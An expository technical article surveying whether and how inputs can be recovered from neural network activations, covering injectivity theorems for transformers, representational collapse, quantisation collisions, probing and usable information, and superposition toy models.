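# Recovering source inputs from compressed internal representations in neural networks

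## What recovering a source means

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The resulting list of numbers is called an activation, or hidden state. A language model has one activation at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation is a mixture, because most of its numbers depend on many parts of the input. Recovering a source means working backwards from this mixture to the input, a part of it, or a concept it contained.

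This problem belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and extracting the knowledge they hold. Both require reading activations correctly. Recovering inputs can also threaten privacy. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which an adversary obtains a language model's hidden states, for instance from a leaked cache, and works out the user's text from them.

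### Two digits in one number

Suppose a network has room for a single number and stores the sum of two digits, a and b, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The 100 possible pairs produce only 19 different sums. If the sum is 7, the input could have been any of eight pairs, from (0, 7) to (7, 0), and it is impossible to determine which one from the 7 alone. A collision occurs when two different inputs produce the same activation.

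A single number has room for both digits, so a lack of room does not explain the loss here. If the network stores a + 10b instead, the pair (3, 4) becomes 43 and every pair gets its own number, so the network loses nothing. If a later step then drops the last digit, much as a computer does when it rounds, 43 becomes 4, which keeps b but loses a.

### Where networks merge their inputs

In image networks, much of the merging happens in convolutions. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured layers of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, that turn a patch of 1,152 numbers into 128. This ninefold reduction can overstate the compression, because real patches may vary in far fewer than 1,152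 independent ways. Many such networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so −2 and −5 become identical.

Pooling layers merge inputs further, because a max-pooling unit passes on only the largest value in a small region. *What is not where* (2018) explains that this value preserves the fact that a visual feature occurred in the region but discards its location, and that each additional pooling layer discards more. A whole layer of pooled values can retain more information than a single value would suggest. *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (Bruna, Szlam and LeCun, 2013) derives conditions under which filtering and pooling preserve at least a fixed fraction of the distance between inputs. It also inverts pooling layers in practice, on handwritten digits and small image patches.

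Language models merge their inputs through attention. Nearly all of them are transformers, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Each token starts as a learned vector. At every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. It adds the result to the residual stream, the running total at that position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. In models that write from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Several attention units, called heads, run in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as gathering information from the residual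 streams at previous positions and writing it into the current one.

A weighted sum also caused the trouble with the two digits. Here, though, the terms are vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, so a network can put different contributions along different directions. This helps keep them separable, as the factor of ten does for b. In superposition, the vector has to hold more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap.

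*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the final-layer vector at the last position because the prediction of the next token usually depends on that vector alone. In that case, an earlier word can affect the prediction only through that vector. Information missing from the vector may still be elsewhere in the model, because the activations at earlier positions remain and the next position can attend to them again.

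In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied this transfer in Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, using sums of three numbers, a task close to the digit example. They replaced each token's activation with its average over many other sums containing the same token, which keeps the token's identity but erases what its position had picked up from the other numbers. Accuracy held when the replacement covered the first 15 layers and collapsed when it covered 16. They then let only the last token attend to the others, and only in the two layers after those 15. The pruned model still answered correctly on 99.5% of the sums that the intact model got right, so two layers are enough to bring three numbers into one vector, at least for addition. For the multiplication of two numbers, the figure was 71%. The experiment does not test whether the three numbers can be read back out of that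 vector.

### Four questions

It is easy to run together several claims about a source being "in" an activation. They have different answers, and different experiments test them.

Inputs are distinguishable if different inputs produce different activations. This depends only on the map from inputs to activations, not on a decoder. For single digits a and b, a + 10b gives every pair a different value, but a + b gives 7 for both (3, 4) and (4, 3). For standard language models, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors. However, Barbero and colleagues prove that some of those vectors become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow longer, so rounding can make them identical.

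Recovering a source means reading it from an activation with a stated decoder. A decoder is any procedure that takes an activation and returns an estimate of the input. The most common kind is a probe, a small model trained on activations to predict one property. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the probe, the data used to train it, the network under study, and that network's own training data. A claim that an activation "encodes" a property is therefore incomplete without a named decoder.

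Attribution divides the credit for an activation among inputs that are already known. If the activation is a + b, the inputs (3, 4) produce 7, of which a supplied 3 and b supplied 4. That answer is correct and complete, but nobody could work it out from the 7 alone. If the activation is a + 10b, the same inputs produce 43. The digit a supplies only 3 of the 43, about 7%, yet it can be recovered perfectly. An input's share of the credit therefore has little to do with how easily it can be recovered. In real networks, the shares are also harder to compute than in a sum. Sharkey and colleagues point out that many gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change in an input would alter the activation, give only a first-order approximation, and sometimes a poor one.

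A decoder can recover information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network stores a + 10b in an activation and only has to report whether b is at least 5. A good decoder will recover the digit a every time, but changing a from 3 to 8 inside the network doesn't change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such leftovers from earlier processing as information that later computation never accesses. Belinkov recounts an experiment in which he and two colleagues deliberately made a linguistic property useless for the task by giving it the same value in every training example. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats probing as a measure of whether information is available, not whether it is causally used, and notes that hidden states contain a lot of information that never shows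 up in the next-token prediction. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation during a run and observing the network's behaviour.

An activation must carry information about a property if a decoder recovers that property on inputs it has not seen before, or if the network demonstrably uses it. But carrying the information does not guarantee that a decoder will recover the property or that the network uses it, as the idle digit a illustrates.

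### Three targets

The difficulty of recovery depends on what one wants back. The most demanding target is usually the exact input, with every word in order. Even exact recovery has to be defined over a stated range of inputs. For example, the code a + 10b gives a different number for every pair of digits, but if a could also be 10, then (10, 0) and (0, 1) would both give 10. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction for transformers. Their components are not one-to-one over every conceivable input, but the whole model can still count as invertible on the restricted set of inputs it actually receives, provided someone can find an inverse in practice.

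A representation can preserve a property of the input without preserving enough to reconstruct the input. If the stored sum of digits a and b is 7, exactly one of them must be odd. But a is odd in four of the eight possible pairs and even in the other four, so the sum doesn't reveal whether a was odd. A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't show which properties survived, and a successful probe for one property provides almost no information about the rest of the input.

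The remaining target is the set of concepts in the input and how they are paired. Suppose the network stores only the sum and product of the digits. If the sum is 7 and the product is 12, the digits must be 3 and 4, but either could be a. Similarly, a description of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same concepts as a description of a blue cube and a red ball. Telling them apart requires information about which concept goes with which object, which is called binding.

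### Measuring what survives

Information theory puts numbers on these losses. Write X for the source and Z for the activation. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about X before anyone looks at Z. It is the average of −log₂ p(x), in bits, and for 100 equally likely pairs it comes to log₂ 100, or 6.64. The conditional entropy H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after a look at Z. Mutual information is the difference:

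I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

A sum of 7 leaves eight equally likely pairs of digits, or 3 bits of uncertainty. A sum of 0 leaves no uncertainty, because only one pair produces it. Averaged over all the sums, 2.61 bits of uncertainty remain, so the sum carries about 4.03 of the original 6.64 bits. The code a + 10b carries all 6.64 bits, but only 3.32 if its last digit is lost. The sum and product together carry 5.74 bits, and the missing 0.9 bits are the order of the digits.

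These totals don't show how well each digit can be recovered. The sum holds 4.03 bits and the truncated code only 3.32, but the truncated code determines b exactly, while the sum gives only 0.71 bits about either digit alone. Most of the information in the sum is useful only to someone who already knows one of the digits.

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. If a network computes Z₂ from Z₁ alone, then I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁). Later layers cannot add information about the input, so once the sum has replaced the digits, further computation cannot recover them. In a transformer, the inequality applies to a whole layer, all positions together. The vector at a single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions, as happened at the last token in the Llama sums.

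If different inputs always produce different activations, mutual information is the same at every layer, however scrambled the activations become, which makes it awkward for studying real networks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer. That integer has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of the language model BERT, but is plainly less useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information, whereas other researchers had concluded from the data processing inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues' reading seems better, since people use probes to learn how accessible something is.

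The alternative they adopt comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. One first fixes a family V of permitted decoders, say all linear ones. Each decoder f turns an activation z into a probability for every possible source x. The V-entropy Hᵥ(X | Z) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](x) that any decoder in the family achieves, and Hᵥ(X) is the lowest average without access to the activation. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

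Iᵥ(Z → X) = Hᵥ(X) − Hᵥ(X | Z)

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear decoders with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to the source's variance times R², the share of that variance the decoder explains.

The digits show how far the two measures can diverge. From the lossless code a + 10b, the best linear decoder explains 99% of the variance of b and 1% of the variance of a. From the lossy sum, it explains 50% of each, so it recovers much more of a from the code that loses information. If a later layer computes the remainder of a + 10b after division by ten, it gets a, and the linear R² for a rises from 0.01 to 1 although the mutual information has not increased. Xu and colleagues make this point with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information for a reader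 with unlimited computing power, but other readers can use it only after decryption.

V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error when one estimates it from a finite sample, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. However, every figure depends on the decoder, and a low one may reflect a weak decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues, who score image layers by R², found that larger decoders kept recovering more from layers with a real bottleneck, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) presents V-information as a way to quantify what downstream models can exploit. But the researcher chooses the family V, and the network's own later layers may do something else entirely.

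### Which evidence answers which question

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Prove when two inputs can or cannot share an activation | Are inputs distinguishable? |
| Toy models | Train or construct small networks whose true features they know | Are features distinguishable and readable, under the toy's assumptions? |
| Sparse autoencoders | Train a network to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions | Can that dictionary of directions read the concepts? |
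| Reconstruction experiments | Rebuild the text or image from its activations | Can a stated decoder read the input? |
| Probes | Train a small decoder, usually for a single property | Can a stated decoder read the property? |
| Attribution | Trace a known input's contributions to the activation | Which inputs shaped it? |
| Interventions | Change an activation during a run and observe the behaviour | Does the network use the information? |
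| Verbalisers | Train a language model to describe activations in words | Can this decoder, whose statements may be false, read the source? |

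## Theorems on whether different inputs stay distinguishable

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations, and Barbero and colleagues proved that some of these activations become arbitrarily close. Both results are correct and consistent with each other, because two vectors can differ by too little for a computer to distinguish them.

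### Why exact collisions are rare

If the network stores the two digits a and b from the earlier example as a + cb, where c is a learned weight, then two different pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) are stored as the same number only if c = (a − a′)/(b′ − b). Over all pairs of single digits, this fraction takes 111 different values, including 1, which gives the plain sum. Any c outside these 111 values gives every pair its own number. A c drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them, because a finite set of points has zero length.

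Nikolaou and colleagues' proof has the same shape, with all the weights of a transformer in place of c. It rests on a property called real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if a convergent power series gives its values near every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so do their sums, products and compositions. A transformer consists of such pieces, so for a fixed prompt s the last-token activation r(s; θ) is a real-analytic function of the weights θ. The same holds for the squared distance between the activations of two prompts:

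h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last activations rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts have different lengths or end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers, so the last activation is the last token's learned vector plus a learned vector for its position. They choose these vectors so that the sums differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, the researchers set up one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies a number that depends on the token there.

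With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs of different prompts. For each pair, the weights that give both prompts the same representation form a set with zero volume. The union of finitely many such sets also has zero volume, so random initial weights avoid every collision with probability one.

Training then changes the weights and might create a collision. Suppose the two-digit network is trained to output the sum, with loss ½(c − 1)². Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the gap between c and 1 by 1 − η. If η = 1, the first step takes every starting value to c = 1, where all the collisions of the plain sum appear. If η is between 0 and 1, c approaches 1 without reaching it. Different starting values stay different, so the probability of landing on any of the other 110 bad values remains zero.

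For the full network, Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent with learning rate η below 1 is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives is also real-analytic, so if it is nonzero at one point, it is nonzero almost everywhere. They show that it is nonzero when all the weights are zero. A step therefore cannot flatten a region of possible weights into a set without volume, and the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps, whichever batches of data the training uses.

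The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between the representations of different inputs. In the two-digit network, 100 steps with η = 0.1 reduce c from 3 to about 1.00005. Different pairs of digits still have different representations, but those of (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only about 0.00005 apart.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite context length, smooth activation functions and exact real-number arithmetic. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but Nikolaou and colleagues list 18 well-known language models that use smooth alternatives.

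Finite-precision arithmetic is the more serious gap. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theorem to every layer and to optimisers such as Adam, but left out weight and gradient clipping and low-precision updates, all of which are common in practice. Weights on a computer lie on a finite grid, as von Strauss notes, so the measure-zero argument no longer applies. For example, if c can take only a few hundred values, 1 may well be among them.

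Von Strauss also states the result as a dichotomy in which, for a given layer and set of prompts, either almost every setting of the weights avoids collisions or no setting does. Some designs fall into the second case. Barbero and colleagues prove that a transformer with neither position information nor a causal mask (which limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions) gives the strings 10 and 1100 the same representation, because its averages preserve the proportion of ones but not their number.

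Position information does not always keep different inputs distinguishable. Nikolaou and colleagues' formal model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Llama and many other current models instead use rotary encodings, which change the attention scores but not the values that attention averages. If the input to such a model is a single token repeated many times with nothing before it, all the values are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same. One copy then produces exactly the same last activation as a thousand copies, whatever the model's weights. Putting a special start token before the prompt prevents this.

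### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code and two large text collections, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion in all. No two activations were within 10⁻⁶ of each other at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Another table in the paper, on quantised models, lists 1.274 for the same final layer at full precision, so these figures are safer to read as orders of magnitude.

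In a more targeted search on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would give only roughly 13 billion pairs.

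Even so, these searches cover very little. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens alone. Nearly all the sampled prompts were also ordinary text or code, which rarely contains the most difficult cases. Most of the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues examined were nearly identical snippets of code, one with extra line breaks at the end. Barbero and colleagues also found trouble with long runs of repeated tokens.

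### Representational collapse

Barbero and colleagues compare a prompt with the same prompt with its last token repeated once. They prove that if the token vectors are bounded and the influence of position fades with distance, the two last-token activations become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows. They call this representational collapse.

This happens because attention weights sum to one. If the attention scores are bounded, each token's weight shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets longer, so adding one more copy of the last token changes the weighted average less and less. Both prompts end in the same token, so the vector that the residual stream carries forward for that token doesn't separate them either. The two prompts' activations at the last token therefore converge after the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

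The theorem gives no input length at which this starts to matter. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a token that scores 10 higher than all the others gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens. A model with sharp attention could therefore avoid the collapse until inputs are very long, but only measurements can show whether it does.

Barbero and colleagues measured this collapse in 2024 in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked the model to count the ones in a string of ones, and compared its final-layer activations with those for a string one digit longer. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. With strings of random digits, the collapse happened at longer lengths. In a similar test, in which the model had to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations clearly different.

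They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini started to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far its most common answer.

The Gemini results are weaker evidence of lost information than the Gemma distances, because Barbero and colleagues didn't measure Gemini's activations. Later positions can still attend to the final zero's own activation, and Gemini did much better when given a hint to check carefully. This suggests that the digit was often still represented but the model failed to retrieve it. Both models are long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

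Nikolaou and colleagues later found no such collapse on ordinary text. In GPT-2 and Gemma3-1B, the minimum distance between prompts rose with length for short prompts and then leveled off. This doesn't contradict the Gemma 7B result, since their prompts were different natural texts, not strings that differ by one repeated digit.

Barbero and colleagues also studied over-squashing, a loss of sensitivity to particular input tokens. They derived an upper bound on how strongly the final activation responds to a small change in a given token. The bound adds up all the routes from that token to the last position, weighting each route by the attention along it. With five tokens and two layers, the first token has five routes because its information can pass through any of the five positions after the first layer, whereas the last token has only one. They use this to explain why Gemini found a zero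 more easily at the start of the string than at the end.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. An upper bound can show that a token has little influence, but not that it has much. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input, although they depend on it. Over-squashing also occurs in graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. Lee notes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) that researchers in that field almost never use such bounds directly because they are impractical at scale. Low sensitivity also does not imply a collision, because a token with tiny influence still changes the activation, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to record the change.

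### How both theorems can hold

If a single attention head gives equal weight to every token in a string of n ones followed by a zero, it outputs their mean, 1 − 1/(n + 1). The mean is different for every n, so in exact arithmetic it determines the length of the string.

Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart, and the format rounds everything in between:

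| Number of ones | Exact mean | Mean stored in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.94737 | 0.94922 |
| 19 | 0.95000 | 0.94922 |
| 170 | 0.99415 | 0.99609 |
| 510 | 0.99804 | 0.99609 |
| 511 | 0.99805 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.99980 | 1 |

The first strings to share a stored mean are those with 18 and 19 ones. From 511 ones onwards, the stored mean is exactly 1, the same as for a string with no zero, so no later step that receives only this number can distinguish the two cases.

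Nikolaou and colleagues fix the maximum length before they compare prompts. Among strings with up to N ones, the two closest means are 1/(N(N + 1)) apart, which is positive for every N. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow without limit, so this gap tends to zero. At N = 1,000 it is about 10⁻⁶, the threshold used in the collision searches.

The amount of information lost to rounding depends on how the head encodes the digits. If it assigns 1 to each zero and 0 to each one, the mean is 1/(n + 1). Floating-point formats such as bf16 space their numbers more finely near zero, so a string with 511 ones gives exactly 1/512, and the final zero remains detectable. Neighbouring lengths first round to the same mean at 189 and 190 ones instead of 18 and 19.

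No encoding can prevent all collisions, though. A Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits in bf16. The model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry almost 17 bits. At around 3,900 tokens, far below the maximum prompt length, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must share one. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, so the calculation doesn't imply that any two sensible texts collide.

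### Margins and rounding

Whether rounding merges two prompts depends on the margin, the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts in a given set. Von Strauss proves that if the margin is m and every activation moves by less than m/2, the activations all stay distinct. The m/2 limit cannot be raised, because two activations at distance m can meet at their midpoint if each moves by m/2.

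This gives a safe step size for quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid. If the grid has step δ, each of the d entries in an activation moves by at most δ/2, and the whole vector moves by at most √d · δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible as long as

δ < m/√d

Von Strauss then looked for collisions in Llama and Qwen models, using a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The models ran in bf16, and no two prompts had identical activations at any layer. Rounding the stored activations to 8 bits also caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs of prompts collide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

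Part of the distortion comes from the choice of grid. Von Strauss used one step size per layer, set by the layer's largest entry. If the largest entry is 15, the 4-bit step is 2, and every entry between −1 and 1 becomes zero. Von Strauss acknowledges that a separate scale for each entry could reduce the distortion.

The condition on δ agrees with these results only loosely, because it guarantees safety below a certain step size but predicts nothing above it. Von Strauss also estimated the margin from the closest 1% of prompts, not the single closest pair, so the true margin may be smaller.

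When Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights instead, they found no collisions. They tested three models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and two larger models with 4-bit weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum distance at the final layer rose from 1.274 to 2.281 with 4-bit weights and to 6.597 with 8-bit weights. They write that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance, but in their table for the three smaller models, it does so in only four of six cases. Larger distances also don't necessarily mean better separation, because the vectors themselves may have grown.

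The two-digit code shows how rounding weights differs from rounding activations. Rounding the weight c from 10.3 to 10 changes the code but still gives every pair of digits its own number, whereas rounding the activation 43 to 40 erases a. Rounding a weight can also lose information. If c went from 1.2 to 1, the code would become the plain sum, which gives many different pairs the same number. The tests on quantised weights are therefore evidence only about five models and a sample of prompts, and no theorem supports them.

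A margin describes only the closest pairs. Von Strauss also estimated a co-Lipschitz constant, which is meant to capture how far an activation moves per changed token. It is the smallest ratio between the distance of two activations and the number of positions at which their prompts differ. This constant fell as prompts got longer, which von Strauss reads as a sign that long prompts are harder to separate. But the estimate came from random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position. Going from 16 to 512 tokens therefore multiplies the denominator by about 32, so the ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same. The distances did largely stay the same, since the margins, measured relative to the average length of the vectors, were fairly stable. Pairs that differ by one edited token would test separability better.

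Rounding errors can also be far larger than 10⁻⁶. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the activations of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on the same prompts in bf16 and in another 16-bit format. The average difference was 0.002 at the first layer and 0.93 at the last. The latter is about as large as the smallest distances between different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. These are different models, and rounding may shift similar prompts in the same direction, so the comparison doesn't show that rounding makes prompts indistinguishable. But identifying a prompt by matching its activation requires allowing for errors of this size if the activations were computed at different precisions.

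### What a failed probe can mean

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This is true for the complete last-token activation of a smooth transformer in exact arithmetic, because the activation determines the prompt and therefore every property that the prompt determines.

This can be false where the theorem doesn't apply. For example, no probe could separate the 1,713 pairs of inputs that collided at 4 bits, because both inputs in each pair have the same vector. The theorem also doesn't cover image networks with ReLU and pooling, or an isolated part of an activation, such as the output of one attention head.

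Even where the claim is true, it explains little, because the theorem already applies to an untrained network with random weights. The last activation of such a network determines whether a film review is positive only in the sense that it determines the text of the review. A failed probe therefore still shows that this kind of decoder could not extract the property from the data it had.

Proving that an input is unique doesn't provide a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' inversion algorithm, SIPIT, needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from activations to outputs. With probability one, different prompts also give different next-token probabilities, so with unlimited data, a model's responses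 are enough to identify the prompt.

They then tried to recover such prompts. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal, had it write 10,000 number sequences, and searched for the instruction using only this data. Seven standard search methods, given 20 attempts each, never found a prompt that named the animal. Hu and colleagues' own method found prompts that named it in 18 of 20 attempts, though these paraphrased the original instruction. No method found the true instruction, even though it fitted the data better than any prompt the searches found, with an average loss of 0.410 against 0.437 for the best of them.

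Different activations can also produce the same behaviour. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 random Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word is always "dog", yet in Llama-3.1-8B the final activations at "lazy" were all at least 6.2 apart.

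## Theory and toy models of several concepts in one vector

To study how a decoder can read several concepts from one activation, theorists replace the network with a toy model in which they know every concept and can work out every vector by hand.

### Concepts as a weighted sum

The model describes an input by n numbers, f₁ to fₙ, one for each feature. A feature might be "written in French" or "mentions a dog", and its value is zero if the input lacks it. Each feature also has a direction wᵢ, a vector with d entries, where d is smaller than n. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

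h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The columns of the matrix W are the directions. Both codes for two digits fit this model with n = 2 and d = 1. The plain sum has the directions 1 and 1, and a + 10b has the directions 1 and 10.

Some real activations add up in roughly this way. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, took an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. Their sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported this, while the pixels of the pictures showed no such effect. (A plain sum of concepts doesn't record which object was pink, which is a separate problem.)

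The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. If all directions have length one, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The sum on the right is the interference, the contribution of all the other active features. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this overlap does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because such features rarely interfere with each other.

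Interference depends on the angles between feature directions. When two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The directions stay perpendicular, though, so rotating them back recovers both values. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to explain why a neuron that responds to several unrelated things doesn't prove superposition.

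The theory compares several kinds of decoder. A linear decoder computes weighted sums of the entries of h and adds constants. A ReLU decoder does the same, then replaces negative results with zero. A sparse-optimisation decoder runs a separate search for each activation, looking for the feature values that reproduce h with the least total activity.

### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect of sparsity with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an inner product of −½.

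| Feature values | Linear readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If only one feature is active, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the decoder recovers the feature's value exactly, whatever its strength. If two features are active at value 1, the decoder identifies both but outputs 0.5 for each, because each feature reduces the other's output by half its own value. The weaker of two active features disappears completely if its value is at most half that of the stronger one.

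The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change h. For example, the values (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (3, 3, 2) all produce the same vector. If all three features are equally active, h is zero, the same as for an empty input, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

Recovery therefore requires some knowledge of which values can occur. If no feature is ever negative and at least one of the three is always zero, a decoder can subtract the lowest of the three linear readings from all three and divide the results by 1.5. The readings (0.5, 0.5, −1) then become (1, 1, 0), which is correct, so the ReLU decoder caused the halved values and no information had been lost. But if features can also be negative, the same vector could come from the third feature alone, at −1. A sparse-optimisation decoder would return that solution because it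 has only one active feature.

Whenever n exceeds d, some change to the feature values leaves h unchanged, so no choice of directions lets a decoder recover every possible f. Recovery can become possible if the values are restricted. For example, if each of the three features can only be 0 or 1, turning one direction slightly makes the three directions sum to a nonzero vector, so a decoder using exact arithmetic can distinguish an input with all three features from one with none. But the difference is small, and rounding may erase it.

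### Two decoders for the same number

Sparsity helps some decoders much more than others. Suppose a representation stores only the difference between two independent features with equal variance, h = f₁ − f₂. As with the sum of two digits, each feature contributes half the variance of h, so the best linear decoder reaches an R² of ½ for either feature. Making both features equally rarer doesn't change this, because the signal and the interference shrink together.

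A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey generalises this. For n independent features with equal variance, the R² values of the best linear decoders add up to at most d, whatever directions encode the features. For example, the code a + 10b gives R² values of about 0.01 for a and 0.99 for b, which add up to 1.

Now suppose that each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder can read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is right unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and it reports neither. This happens with probability p², and the variance of a feature is p(1 − p), so

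R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

R² is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. The advantage depends on sparsity, and this ReLU decoder does worse than the linear one if p is above ⅓.

When a linear probe reaches an R² of only 0.5 on a feature, a slightly different decoder may therefore be able to recover that feature almost perfectly.

### How many dimensions a decoder needs

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the width d that a single linear decoder needs to estimate every feature's value to within ε on every input with at most k active features. The values can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The paper proves that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

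The lower bound holds for ε greater than √5 · k^1.5/√n, which is about 0.07 for a million features with ten active. Shi and colleagues restate the bound for fixed ε below ½, sufficiently large n, and k that is at least 2 and grows no faster than log n. The bound needs some upper limit on ε because a decoder that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1.

The square of k comes from the worst case, where k features are active and all interfere in the same direction. Their overlaps add up, so each must be smaller than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow with k²/ε².

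Garg and colleagues show that no better choice of directions avoids this. They build a matrix of how strongly each feature affects each reading, which has rank at most d. A theorem by Alon implies that if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k. They then use a counting argument to show that some feature has overlaps this large with at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, so activating those k together breaks the guarantee.

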